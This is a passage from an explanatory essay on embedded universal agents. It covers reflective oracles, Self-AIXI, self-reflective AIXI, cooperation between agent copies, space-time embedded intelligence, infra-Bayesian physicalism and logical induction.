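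This makes it easier to handle more than two possible outputs. The oracle assigns each output a switching point, and these points must add up to 1. It can also keep actions and percepts separate, so it never fills in a missing action with a camera image. The paper proves that limit computable oracles of this kind exist.

The proof of the Thompson sampling result covers arbitrary computable extensive-form games. These can be single, endless games in which players take turns, hide information from one another or never face the same situation twice. The prior must assign definite probabilities that sum to one, because otherwise the agent might fail to draw an environment.

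The same methods help with Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them all. The original analysis of Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's policy belonged to the class of policies the agent considers, but gave no example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class. Self-AIXI can therefore have consistent beliefs about itself, but this does not prove that it learns to act optimally. The original optimality proof also requires a condition on how the agent evaluates actions it does not take, and nobody has shown that any class of policies satisfies that condition.

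### Which oracle?

There are many reflective oracles, and they can lead to different behavior. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road and get a reward of 1 if they choose the same side. One reflective oracle makes both choose left, another makes both choose right, and a third makes each toss a fair coin. With the third, the drivers choose different sides half the time, but it is just as reflective as the other two.

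Oracles can also differ in how they answer questions about machines that never output anything. The definition doesn't restrict these answers, so any set of probabilities is built into some reflective oracle. One could even contain the solution to the halting problem, although no single method can extract that solution from every reflective oracle. The oracle is therefore another arbitrary choice, much like the reference machine.

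The theorems about several agents also require all the agents to use the same oracle. If one driver's oracle predicts that both will choose left and the other's predicts that both will choose right, they will choose different sides the first time they meet, and both will be surprised. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for people. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for one agent reasoning about itself. Such an agent can also learn about a computable world that uses no oracle, because that world is in its hypothesis class.

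### Computation, damage and self-trust

Reflective oracles make an ideal agent's beliefs about itself consistent, but they do not make the agent practical. For just ten questions, the procedure for constructing a limit computable oracle must consider about 10^30 possible tables, and it gives no signal when its answers are final. Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that reflective oracles do not exist in the real world. They expect that real systems predicting one another will need to be uncertain about mathematical facts, and reflective AIXI has no such uncertainty.

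Reflective AIXI gains nothing from a faster processor, because its definition still treats computation as free. It can represent a future agent that uses the same oracle, but the theorems do not show how it should improve its own code.

Reflective oracles also leave the boundary between agent and environment in place. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear accident. Radiation in one room flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to the room because each time it plans to behave properly once inside. Reflective AIXI would do the same if it also planned as though it would control all its later actions.

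Wyeth instead proposes an agent that uses a reflective oracle to predict the whole history, including its own actions, and plans only one step ahead. The oracle places the agent's behavior within its hypothesis class, which removes the main obstacle to proving that joint AIXI predicts well. The agent could learn that it tends to misbehave after entering the room. Wyeth argues that its estimates will become accurate if a machine with the oracle can compute the environment, the agent's policy and the effect of the radiation, and if every action always has some fixed chance of occurring.

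But an agent that predicts its own behavior may not trust itself. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent on an island wants to reach a second island and is an excellent swimmer. Once in the water, it could swim or let itself drown. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. The agent jumps in only if it assigns a probability above 1/2 to its swimming. If its initial probability is lower, it stays on the island and never finds out that it would have swum. Reflective AIXI would instead plan to jump and then swim.

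Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in its own future choices would do almost as well as an optimal planner. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. He suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair the proof, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

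## What other ways of placing the agent inside its world have been proposed?

Wyeth's agent may stay on its island because it predicts its later choices instead of planning them. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent with the same feature, Self-AIXI, for a different purpose. AIXI plans its whole future in every cycle and discards the work when the next percept arrives. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero waste less of their planning because they train a network to predict the moves that their search will choose. Catt and colleagues wanted a universal agent that learns in this way and eventually does as well as AIXI.

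### Learning to predict one's own plans

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of environments, ξ, and adds a mixture ζ of policies that it might be following. Its own actions update the weights in ζ, just as percepts update the weights in ξ. After history h it takes the action

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_{a}\,Q_\xi^{\zeta}(h,a)$$

where Q is the expected discounted reward from taking action a now and then behaving as ζ predicts. AIXI's formula has a maximum for every future cycle, and this one has a maximum only for the present.

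In the earlier choice between Left and Right with three steps to go, suppose Self-AIXI assigns probability q to choosing well after the first step and probability 1 − q to pressing at random. If it will choose well, Right first is worth 3.4 and Left first is worth 3. If it will press at random, Right first is worth 2.2 and Left first is worth 2.6. Self-AIXI therefore tries Right only if q is above 1/2, whereas AIXI always tries Right here because it assumes it will choose well afterward.

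Self-AIXI can improve because its choice is never worse, by its own estimate, than the behavior it predicted. Meulemans and colleagues explain that the agent at first plans one step ahead. Once ζ has learned to predict this, Q measures the value of behavior that already includes one step of planning, so maximizing Q again has the effect of planning two steps ahead, and so on.

Catt and colleagues prove that in every environment μ in the hypothesis class,

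$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_S}\big[V_\xi^{*}(h_{<t})-V_\xi^{\pi_S}(h_{<t})\big]\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

The bracket is the difference between AIXI's value under ξ, which is the highest of any policy, and Self-AIXI's. Self-AIXI therefore converges to AIXI, including its mistakes. On the reference machine that gives environment C so much weight, AIXI presses Left forever, and an agent that matches AIXI's expected reward under ξ has no reason to do anything else.

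The theorem requires Self-AIXI's policy to be in the class of policies that ζ covers. Adding it by hand changes ζ, which may change the policy. Wyeth and colleagues showed that a class built with a reflective oracle removes this problem.

The other assumption is harder to justify. It concerns the agent's shortfall, which is the amount by which the behavior it predicts for itself falls below the best possible. Catt and colleagues assume that the largest shortfall any next action could leave is less than 1/γ times the shortfall expected after the agent's actual next action, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the largest shortfall can be at most about 11% larger than the expected one. The limit is needed because small errors compound. If the two shortfalls are equal, an agent that loses less than β at each step ends up within 10β of the optimum, but if the largest is 5% larger than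 the expected one, the bound is already about 18β.

On Wyeth's island, an agent that expects to drown has a shortfall of 0.5 if it stays and 1 if it jumps, so the ratio is 2 and the condition fails. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that this "essentially assumes the conclusion", because the agent would have to know that it would swim before it had ever jumped in.

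The approach has some practical evidence behind it. Catt and colleagues built approximations of both agents from the same components, context-tree weighting and random sampling of futures. The self-predicting version outperformed the other in three test environments and matched it in two.

Self-AIXI is still a dualistic agent. It treats its actions as evidence only about its policy and its percepts as evidence only about its environment, so it cannot infer from its own choice what a copy of itself will do.

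### A single prior over universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, removes this separation. Its hypotheses, called universes, each assign probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and the agent updates a mixture of them on both. Joint AIXI does the same with Solomonoff's prior, but its own behavior may lie outside its hypothesis class. Meulemans and colleagues first work out what happens if the true universe has positive weight, then construct hypothesis classes for which it does.

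Their main application is the prisoner's dilemma between copies. Suppose two identical agents play repeatedly and care only about the next round. Neither knows the other is a copy, but each assigns a prior probability α to facing one, and otherwise assumes the opponent's policy is drawn independently from the same prior. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating is better once the probability of facing a copy exceeds 1/3.

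In this example, α is 0.1, both agents start by defecting, and each of the first three rounds of mutual defection rules out half of the remaining policies by weight. If the agents are copies, only one policy has to defect to produce this history, but if they are independent, two do.

| Round | Weight of policies that fit so far | Probability of facing a copy | Both agents' move |
|---|---|---|---|
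| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.18 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.47 | Cooperate |

The agents continue to cooperate because every matching move is more evidence that they are copies. The outcome depends on α, though. If policies that respond to defection by defecting forever have 10% of the prior weight, agents with α below about 5% never start cooperating.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favors a large α. If one player's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated players takes about 2,000, while describing two copies takes about 1,000 plus a short instruction to duplicate the program. More generally, they prove that under Solomonoff's prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. They call such links functional similarities.

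They also define an equilibrium for agents that reason this way. Each agent responds optimally to its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choice correlates with the others' choices, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation between copies meets this definition, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. In repeated games where players see all past moves and know their own payoffs, the agents' play comes arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium.

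All this requires each agent's prior to cover a universe containing agents that use the same prior. Reflective oracles can provide such a prior, and Meulemans and colleagues add an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This inductor predicts by weighing programs as hypotheses, and those programs may use its predictions. A program can therefore describe a world whose inhabitants predict one another with the inductor. The definition is circular, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor satisfying it exists. Its hypotheses include every computable universe, so by Putnam's argument no program can compute it.

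The new agent improves on AIXI less than the examples suggest. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an ordinary dualistic agent also learns to cooperate if its prior gives enough weight to an environment that copies its move (the "mirror" program from the earlier discussion of AIXI and its copy). In general environments, the two kinds of agent have the same set of possible equilibria. But the dualistic agent falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other agent's, while the new agent treats its cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. The new agent also has a better reason to give substantial weight to the hypothesis that their moves will match.

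A second result severely limits what the equilibrium guarantees outside repeated games. For any environment and any deterministic policies, some set of beliefs makes those policies an equilibrium. For example, two agents that sit idle forever are in equilibrium if each believes that any other action would be disastrous, because neither ever tests the belief. This is the same problem as the dogmatic prior, and Meulemans and colleagues conclude that such agents need stronger forms of exploration.

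An agent can predict its own actions and still ignore those predictions when planning. The fully optimizing version of the new agent learns an accurate model of its own behavior but plans as AIXI does, by maximizing over every later action. It could learn that it tends to misbehave in a radioactive room and still plan to behave properly there. Meulemans and colleagues also study agents that plan a fixed number of steps and then rely on the self-model for later actions. The proof that these agents approach optimal planning requires a version of the condition that fails on the island.

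### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth calls his agent, the one on the island, self-reflective AIXI. He says it combines two existing ideas, a joint prior and one-step planning, and adds little new mathematics.

| Agent | What its own action is evidence about | How it treats its later actions |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Nothing | Assumes it will choose the best |
| Self-AIXI | Its policy | Predicts them |
| Meulemans and colleagues' fully optimizing agent | Its policy and its environment | Assumes it will choose the best |
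| Self-reflective AIXI | Its policy and its environment | Predicts them |

With a reflective oracle, the middle column matters less than it seems to. A machine that predicts whole histories can also give the probability of the next action or percept, so it can serve as a policy or an environment. Any policy and environment can also be combined into a machine that predicts whole histories. Wyeth uses this to show that Self-AIXI's separate beliefs and the joint beliefs agree up to a constant factor. In his view, Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. Without the oracle, this argument fails because joint AIXI's mixture does not dominate AIXI's.

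A constant factor can still determine what an agent does. Seven bits were enough to make AIXI dogmatic, and whether copies cooperate depends on the value of α. Wyeth's result is therefore compatible with the emphasis Meulemans and colleagues place on joint beliefs, which concerns how much weight an agent gives to similarity before it has much evidence.

Wyeth's agent can learn to allow for random hardware faults, such as those caused by radiation. It does less well if a fault always swaps Left and Right, because it still selects Left when it wants to go left, and its body goes right. Wyeth and Hutter had designed another variant of AIXI that handles this by recalculating which actions it really chose in the past. Wyeth considers the simpler agent's behavior acceptable, because a decision theory should identify the action one wants, assuming one has control.

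Wyeth still has no working proof that self-reflective AIXI comes close to optimal play, and he sets aside limits on computation. He no longer expects the theory of AIXI to address them directly, because an agent with unlimited computation has no use for a calculator or scratch paper. He acknowledges that a theory of unlimited embedded agents could turn out to be a "theory of nothing", since every agent inside a world with limited computation is itself limited. One could treat the theory as a limit in which computing power grows, but the result might depend on how fast the agent's power grows compared with that of its world.

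### An agent made of bits

Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence removes the boundary between agent and environment. In its most extreme version, the agent is a set of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world, with no separate machine of its own and no channels for actions and percepts. The world's ordinary rules determine what happens to those bits, which may act like a program, change gradually or disappear.

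The designer chooses only the initial bits. In outline, the best agent of at most l bits is

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi\,:\,\ell(\pi)\le l}\;\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[\,u(\text{future})\;\big|\;\text{the world starts with } \pi \text{ in it}\,\big]$$

where ρ is the designer's probability distribution over worlds and u is the designer's utility function. If l is 20, there are about two million candidates, so one of them has the highest expected utility.

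This definition accounts for all the physical facts that AIXI leaves out. A slow program loses utility because the world changes while it computes. If an anvil will crush the agent, the expected utility reflects that. Heat, radiation and neighbors who read the agent's code need no special treatment because they are all events in the same computation.

But the definition does not describe how the best agent reasons. AIXI's formula specifies how an agent should learn and plan, and theorems about prediction follow from it. Here any reasoning has to happen inside π, and nothing guarantees that π reasons at all. If ρ were concentrated on a world where a door opens for one password, the best agent might be little more than the password. A broader ρ would favor strings that can adapt, but choosing ρ raises the same difficulty as choosing a reference machine. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model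 seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Vanessa Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) starts from the premise that an agent smaller than its world cannot have a hypothesis that describes the world completely, so it should not need one. In infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind the proposal, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, the set might contain every distribution in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, with no constraint on the odd-numbered bits. The true environment only has to be consistent with the hypothesis, so some of the environment's behavior can be uncomputable.

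The agent evaluates each policy by its worst expected result among the distributions in the set. In matching pennies, suppose a hypothesis leaves the opponent's choice completely open. Always showing heads and always showing tails then both have a worst case of 0, while tossing a fair coin guarantees an expected 1/2 if the opponent cannot see the toss in advance. The agent therefore reaches the equilibrium strategy without a model of its opponent, even if the opponent is an AIXI that no program can simulate. The worst-case rule also makes the agent cautious. With only this hypothesis, it would toss a coin even against an opponent who always shows heads. To exploit that opponent, it also needs a more specific hypothesis.

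The "physicalism" in the title refers to a further change, in what the hypotheses describe. AIXI's hypotheses describe what the agent will perceive, which gives the agent a privileged position. Kosoy's describe the physical world together with the outputs of computer programs. A mathematical rule determines which programs a given world is running, and the agent locates itself by finding where its own program runs. A world can therefore contain several copies of the agent, or none. The agent's utility depends on which programs run and what they output.

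Under this rule, the agent can never consider it bad that an additional program runs, which is an odd restriction on its values. For example, it could not prefer that a program simulating someone's suffering had never run.

Wyeth finds infra-Bayesianism increasingly promising, and describes it as a search for algorithms with provably good properties. His reservation is that researchers who build an agent this way may have trouble showing that it is a good model of superintelligence, because a real superintelligence could have carried the same search further. AIXI avoids this objection because by definition it has unlimited computation.

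### Uncertainty about calculations

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* mainly surveys unsolved problems. One arises once an agent can reason about its own code. Suppose such an agent must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It looks for proofs of what it would receive in each case and takes the note with the higher proven payoff. Let φ be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

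If the agent finds a proof of φ first, it will take the $5. The statement "I take the $10" is then false, and φ is true because in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The agent's proof system can formalize this argument, so it proves that if φ is provable, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves φ, and the agent takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 is worthless.

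AIXI avoids this trap because it treats its actions as inputs and never predicts them. Self-reflective AIXI would probably become almost certain of what it will do after reading its own source code. Like joint AIXI, it could still calculate what to expect from an action it is very unlikely to take, but the answer might depend mostly on unusual hypotheses.

*Embedded Agency* also asks how an agent should reason about calculations it has not finished. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give a partial answer in *Logical Induction*, with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. The probabilities act as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, so their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.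 The algorithm sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose a short program lists an endless series of true statements whose proofs get longer and longer. If the market kept pricing each new one at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy the next. It would never risk more than 50 cents at a time, and its profits would have no limit. The price of new statements in the series must therefore approach $1, even though the proofs arrive much later. If instead the statements concern distant digits of π and no trader can find a pattern, the market gives each possible digit a probability of about 1/10.

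The same method handles some questions about itself. Suppose there is a daily series of statements, each saying that its own price that day is below 50 cents. If a price were clearly below 50 cents, the statement would be true and its price too low, and if it were clearly above, the statement would be false and its price too high. The prices therefore converge to 50 cents, much as a reflective oracle answers a question about its own answer with a fair coin toss. Unlike a reflective oracle, a logical inductor is computable.

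Logical induction therefore supplies the uncertainty about calculations that AIXI lacks, but it only predicts. An agent built on it still needs a rule for evaluating actions the agent is nearly certain not to take. Because the algorithm is computable, Putnam's argument can also be used to construct sequences that it fails to predict. It guarantees only that no polynomial-time trader can exploit such failures without limit. This guarantee holds in the long run and does not specify how soon prices become reliable.

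The algorithm also takes far longer to run than the traders it defends against. Wyeth makes a similar complaint about current attempts to base a decision theory on uncertain calculations, which are supposed to beat every polynomial-time method but need exponential time themselves. AIXItl also outperforms its rivals only by running much longer.
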